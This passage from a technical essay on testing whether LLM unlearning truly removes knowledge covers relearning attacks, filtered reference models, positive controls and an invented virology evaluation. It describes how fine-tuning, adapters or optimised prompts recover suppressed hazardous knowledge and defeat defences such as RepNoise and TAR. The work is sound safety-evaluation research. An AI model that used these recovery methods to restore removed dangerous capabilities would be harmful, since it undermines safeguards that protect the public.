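The birthday result was also sensitive to small changes in the data. An earlier version of the set accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birthdays. With that version, retraining brought the information back after unlearning. Correcting the duplicates reversed this conclusion for two of the three methods.

### What fast relearning shows

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests can create the knowledge they are meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have known about them, but its accuracy on other questions from the same set still improved significantly.

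Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns that the questions share, but there may also be a simpler reason. The set has ten questions on each of 200 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the model could have learned about an author from one question and used it to answer another. Either way, better answers to held-out questions don't prove hidden knowledge without the same test on a model that lacks the knowledge.

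Deeb and Roger's 31.2% is a check of this kind, but only for the birthdays. They had no model that lacked the facts in the other three sets, so shared patterns may explain some of the recovery there. They can hardly explain a return to nearly the original score. A filtered model would allow a direct correction:

retained share = (tested model − filtered model) ÷ (original model − filtered model)

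All three scores measure performance on held-out facts after the same retraining. If retraining makes every model a little better at guessing, comparing the scores mostly cancels out that improvement.

The same objection applies to prompts. Łucki and colleagues searched for a 100-token string that would bring back hazardous knowledge when placed before a question, and raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode enough answers for that score. But Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on only six questions, so it is unclear how it could have come to encode the answers to the rest. This kind of calculation doesn't help with fine-tuning, because an adapter with millions of parameters has room for every answer, so any limit on what it could have learned has to come from the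 training data.

Fast relearning may also occur because a model has all the prerequisites of the target capability, even if it has none of the capability itself. Comparison with a filtered reference, a model trained on the same general data but without the target data, separates this explanation from hidden capability because the reference learned the same prerequisites. If the tested model relearns faster and the two models are otherwise equally good, the extra speed probably comes from something the tested model retained from the target data.

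Lee, Foote and colleagues made an unusually clean version of this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same predictions.

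When all three models were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference and the new network, which learned at about the same rate. This held at every learning rate tested, and also when the target was multiplication and division instead of Korean. Copying the reference model's outputs had evidently not removed the Korean from the bilingual model's weights, and no test of the outputs alone would have revealed this. General prerequisites for learning Korean cannot explain the gap, since the reference had seen the same amount of English.

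The experiment does not show exactly what the weights had kept. It might have been a large part of the language, or only features such as common word endings that make Korean quicker to learn. For facts, Deeb and Roger's design can distinguish retained knowledge from helpful features, because such features do not help a model guess a random birthday. The design does not work for skills, because a model that practises multiplication on some problems should get better at others whether or not it knew how to multiply before. The only real standard of comparison for a skill is therefore the learning curve of a filtered model.

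### How hard to try

A relearning test that recovers no capability may have been too weak. RepNoise is a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by adding noise to a model's internal states on harmful text. Deeb and Roger tested it with an unusually wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An evaluator who tried only one or two settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

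A fine-tuning test can mislead if it uses too little data or too much. Ten examples may be too few to undo a persistent block, as with NPO, but a large body of target text will teach the subject to a model that never learned it. Roland and colleagues, who used only a small sample per domain, expect that much more data would partly restore the capability even in filtered models. It is best to test several amounts, from a few examples up to what a realistic attacker could collect, and to fine-tune the filtered model on each amount too.

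What a recovery shows depends on the fine-tuning data. If unrelated text brings the target knowledge back, the knowledge was almost certainly there. Fine-tuning on text about the target is more likely to expose hidden knowledge, but a recovery is then weaker evidence because the model may have learned the facts from that text, unless the evaluator kept the test facts out of it. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know how a developer did the unlearning should therefore try both questions and running text.

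Learning rate and training length can determine the result of a fine-tuning test. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes during training, and if it is too high, the model is damaged before the knowledge can return. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, the highest 32 times the lowest, and measured accuracy after each of six passes over the data. They reported the best result, which makes sense because an attacker would also keep the best version. But they selected it using the same questions on which they reported accuracy, which slightly inflates the score. The inflation hardly matters for a recovery of 40 points, but it matters for a difference of 3. Choosing the learning rate and number of passes on a separate set of questions avoids the problem.

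Training all the weights gives the most freedom to undo a block, but an adapter is not always the weaker test. Deeb and Roger note that TAR, another defence against fine-tuning, is vulnerable to methods that train only a few parameters. Recovery through a very small adapter is also more convincing evidence of stored knowledge, because the adapter can hold less new information. It makes sense to try both methods and repeat each with several random seeds, because a single run can fail or succeed by chance.

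The best safeguard against a weak test is a *positive control*, a model known to hide the capability. If a test doesn't detect the capability in that model, a negative result on other models is little evidence that they lack it. Deeb and Roger built such a control with their invented birthdays. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, with the second half frozen, until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the target birthdays, compared with 82% on other birthdays. The knowledge was still in the first half, which had not changed, and retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model could also serve as a positive control, since it behaves like a filtered model but relearns much faster.

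Even a strong test has blind spots. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on T would then remove the blocks on those facts and leave the blocks on V in place. The survey also mentions studies in which relearning made models avoid the subject altogether. These are some common signs that a relearning test needs a closer look:

| Sign | Likely cause |
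|---|---|
| Held-out facts return after a few examples, but not in the filtered model | The removal only suppressed them |
| The filtered model improves just as much | Related questions, shared patterns or good prerequisites |
| The model cannot even learn the facts in its training set | Unsuitable settings, a defence against fine-tuning, or a damaged model |
| The positive control does not recover | The test is too weak |
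| Target and general scores rise together | Fine-tuning is repairing general damage |
| Training facts return faster than in the filtered model, but held-out facts do not | Separate blocks on each fact, or leftover features that speed up learning |

### When nobody can afford a filtered model

Without a filtered reference, an evaluator can still establish that knowledge is present, but it is much harder to establish that knowledge is absent. If fine-tuning on ordinary web text restores a model's virology score to its old level, as it did for Doshi and Stickland, the evaluator has little need for a reference to conclude that the knowledge was still there.

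An easier substitute is to make up facts that no model could have seen. The evaluator writes questions about invented viruses in the style of the real questions, retrains the tested model on some of them and tests it on the others. Any improvement must come from shared patterns or practice with the format. Subtracting it from the improvement on real facts estimates how much hidden knowledge the model had. The estimate depends on how closely the invented questions match the real ones, which may contain clues that the invented ones lack.

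A better test is for the developer to plant random facts in the target data before pretraining and keep a matching set out. If the model scores higher on the planted facts than on the others after ablation and retraining, that would be direct evidence of leakage. Chance decides which set each fact goes in, so prerequisites and clues can't favour the planted facts on average. The model has to learn the planted facts during pretraining, because facts taught afterwards can be easier to remove. The test measures memory for isolated facts, not understanding or skill.

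A developer can also train a small modular model and a small filtered one, compare how they relearn, and hope the relationship holds at full size. Roland and colleagues' experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters offer some support for this, but nobody has checked it at the scale of the leading models.

When the labels for filtering do not exist, a model trained to copy a suppressed one could stand in for the filtered reference. Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability with ordinary unlearning, then trained a new network to copy the suppressed model. The new network relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered one. A variant that uses less compute starts from a partly randomised version of the suppressed model instead of a new network. At its strongest setting, it matched filtering's resistance to relearning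 with 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But if the suppressed model's outputs still reveal some of the capability, the copy will learn that too. It will then relearn faster than a filtered model would, and a model with hidden capability could pass the test.

### A worked evaluation

In this invented example, a developer has trained a model with a removable virology module and wants to know whether deleting the module removes the capability. The evaluator compares four models: the original with its module on, the original with the module deleted, the original after post-hoc unlearning, and a reference model trained on filtered data.

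The evaluator writes 1,000 four-choice questions about virology facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and divides them into five groups of 200. Each group is the test set in one of five rounds. In each round, the evaluator retrains the network on 700 of the other 800 questions and uses the remaining 100 to choose the learning rate, the training length, and whether to train all the weights or an adapter. The evaluator repeats the procedure with three random seeds and averages the results.

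| Model | Before retraining | After 50 facts | After 700 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| Ablated | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| Unlearned | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| Filtered | 25% | 27% | 30% |

Before retraining, the ablated, unlearned and filtered models score within 2 points of each other, about one standard error. From these scores alone, a reader would probably conclude that ablation and unlearning had both worked, and might even prefer unlearning because its score is lower.

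Retraining raises the filtered model's score by 5 points. That model was never trained on the facts, so the gain comes from practice and from patterns in the questions. The unlearned model gains 44 points, most of them from the first 50 facts. Its retained share is (70 − 30) ÷ (75 − 30), or 89%, so its weights still hold nearly everything the original model learned from the target data.

After retraining, the ablated model scores 3 points higher than the filtered one, which is a retained share of about 7%. It was already 2 points ahead before retraining, so there is little sign of hidden knowledge. But the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, which gives a 90% interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points. The true retained share could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

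The evaluator then runs several controls:

- All four models get more than 95% of the retraining facts right afterwards, so the retraining worked.
- On a general test, the ablated and filtered models stay within a point of each other, so damage does not explain why the ablated model recovers so little.
- As a positive control, the evaluator uses an ablated model from a deliberately leaky training run, in which virology text often updated the base. It goes from 31% to 48%, so the test can detect partial leakage as well as an almost intact capability.
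- On questions about invented viruses, the ablated and filtered models both reach 29% after retraining, so neither is better at exploiting patterns in the questions.
- To reach the original's loss on virology papers, the filtered model needs 20 million tokens of similar text, the ablated model 18 million and the unlearned model 2 million. These are speed-ups of 1.1 and 10. Unlike the questions, this comparison would also pick up leftover features and skills.

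The unlearned model fails, and the developer should treat it as a model that knows virology. The ablated model is close to the filtered one on every measure, but it would not yet count as equivalent if the evaluator had set a margin of 5 points in advance, because the interval extends to 6.4. If the scores stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 2,900 questions to bring the upper end down to 5, and repeated pretraining runs to show that the result was not due to chance in a single run. Until then, the evaluator can report that deleting the module removed at least about 86% of what the target data had added on these questions, and that an attacker with 20 million tokens of virology papers could teach the subject to either the ablated or the filtered model.
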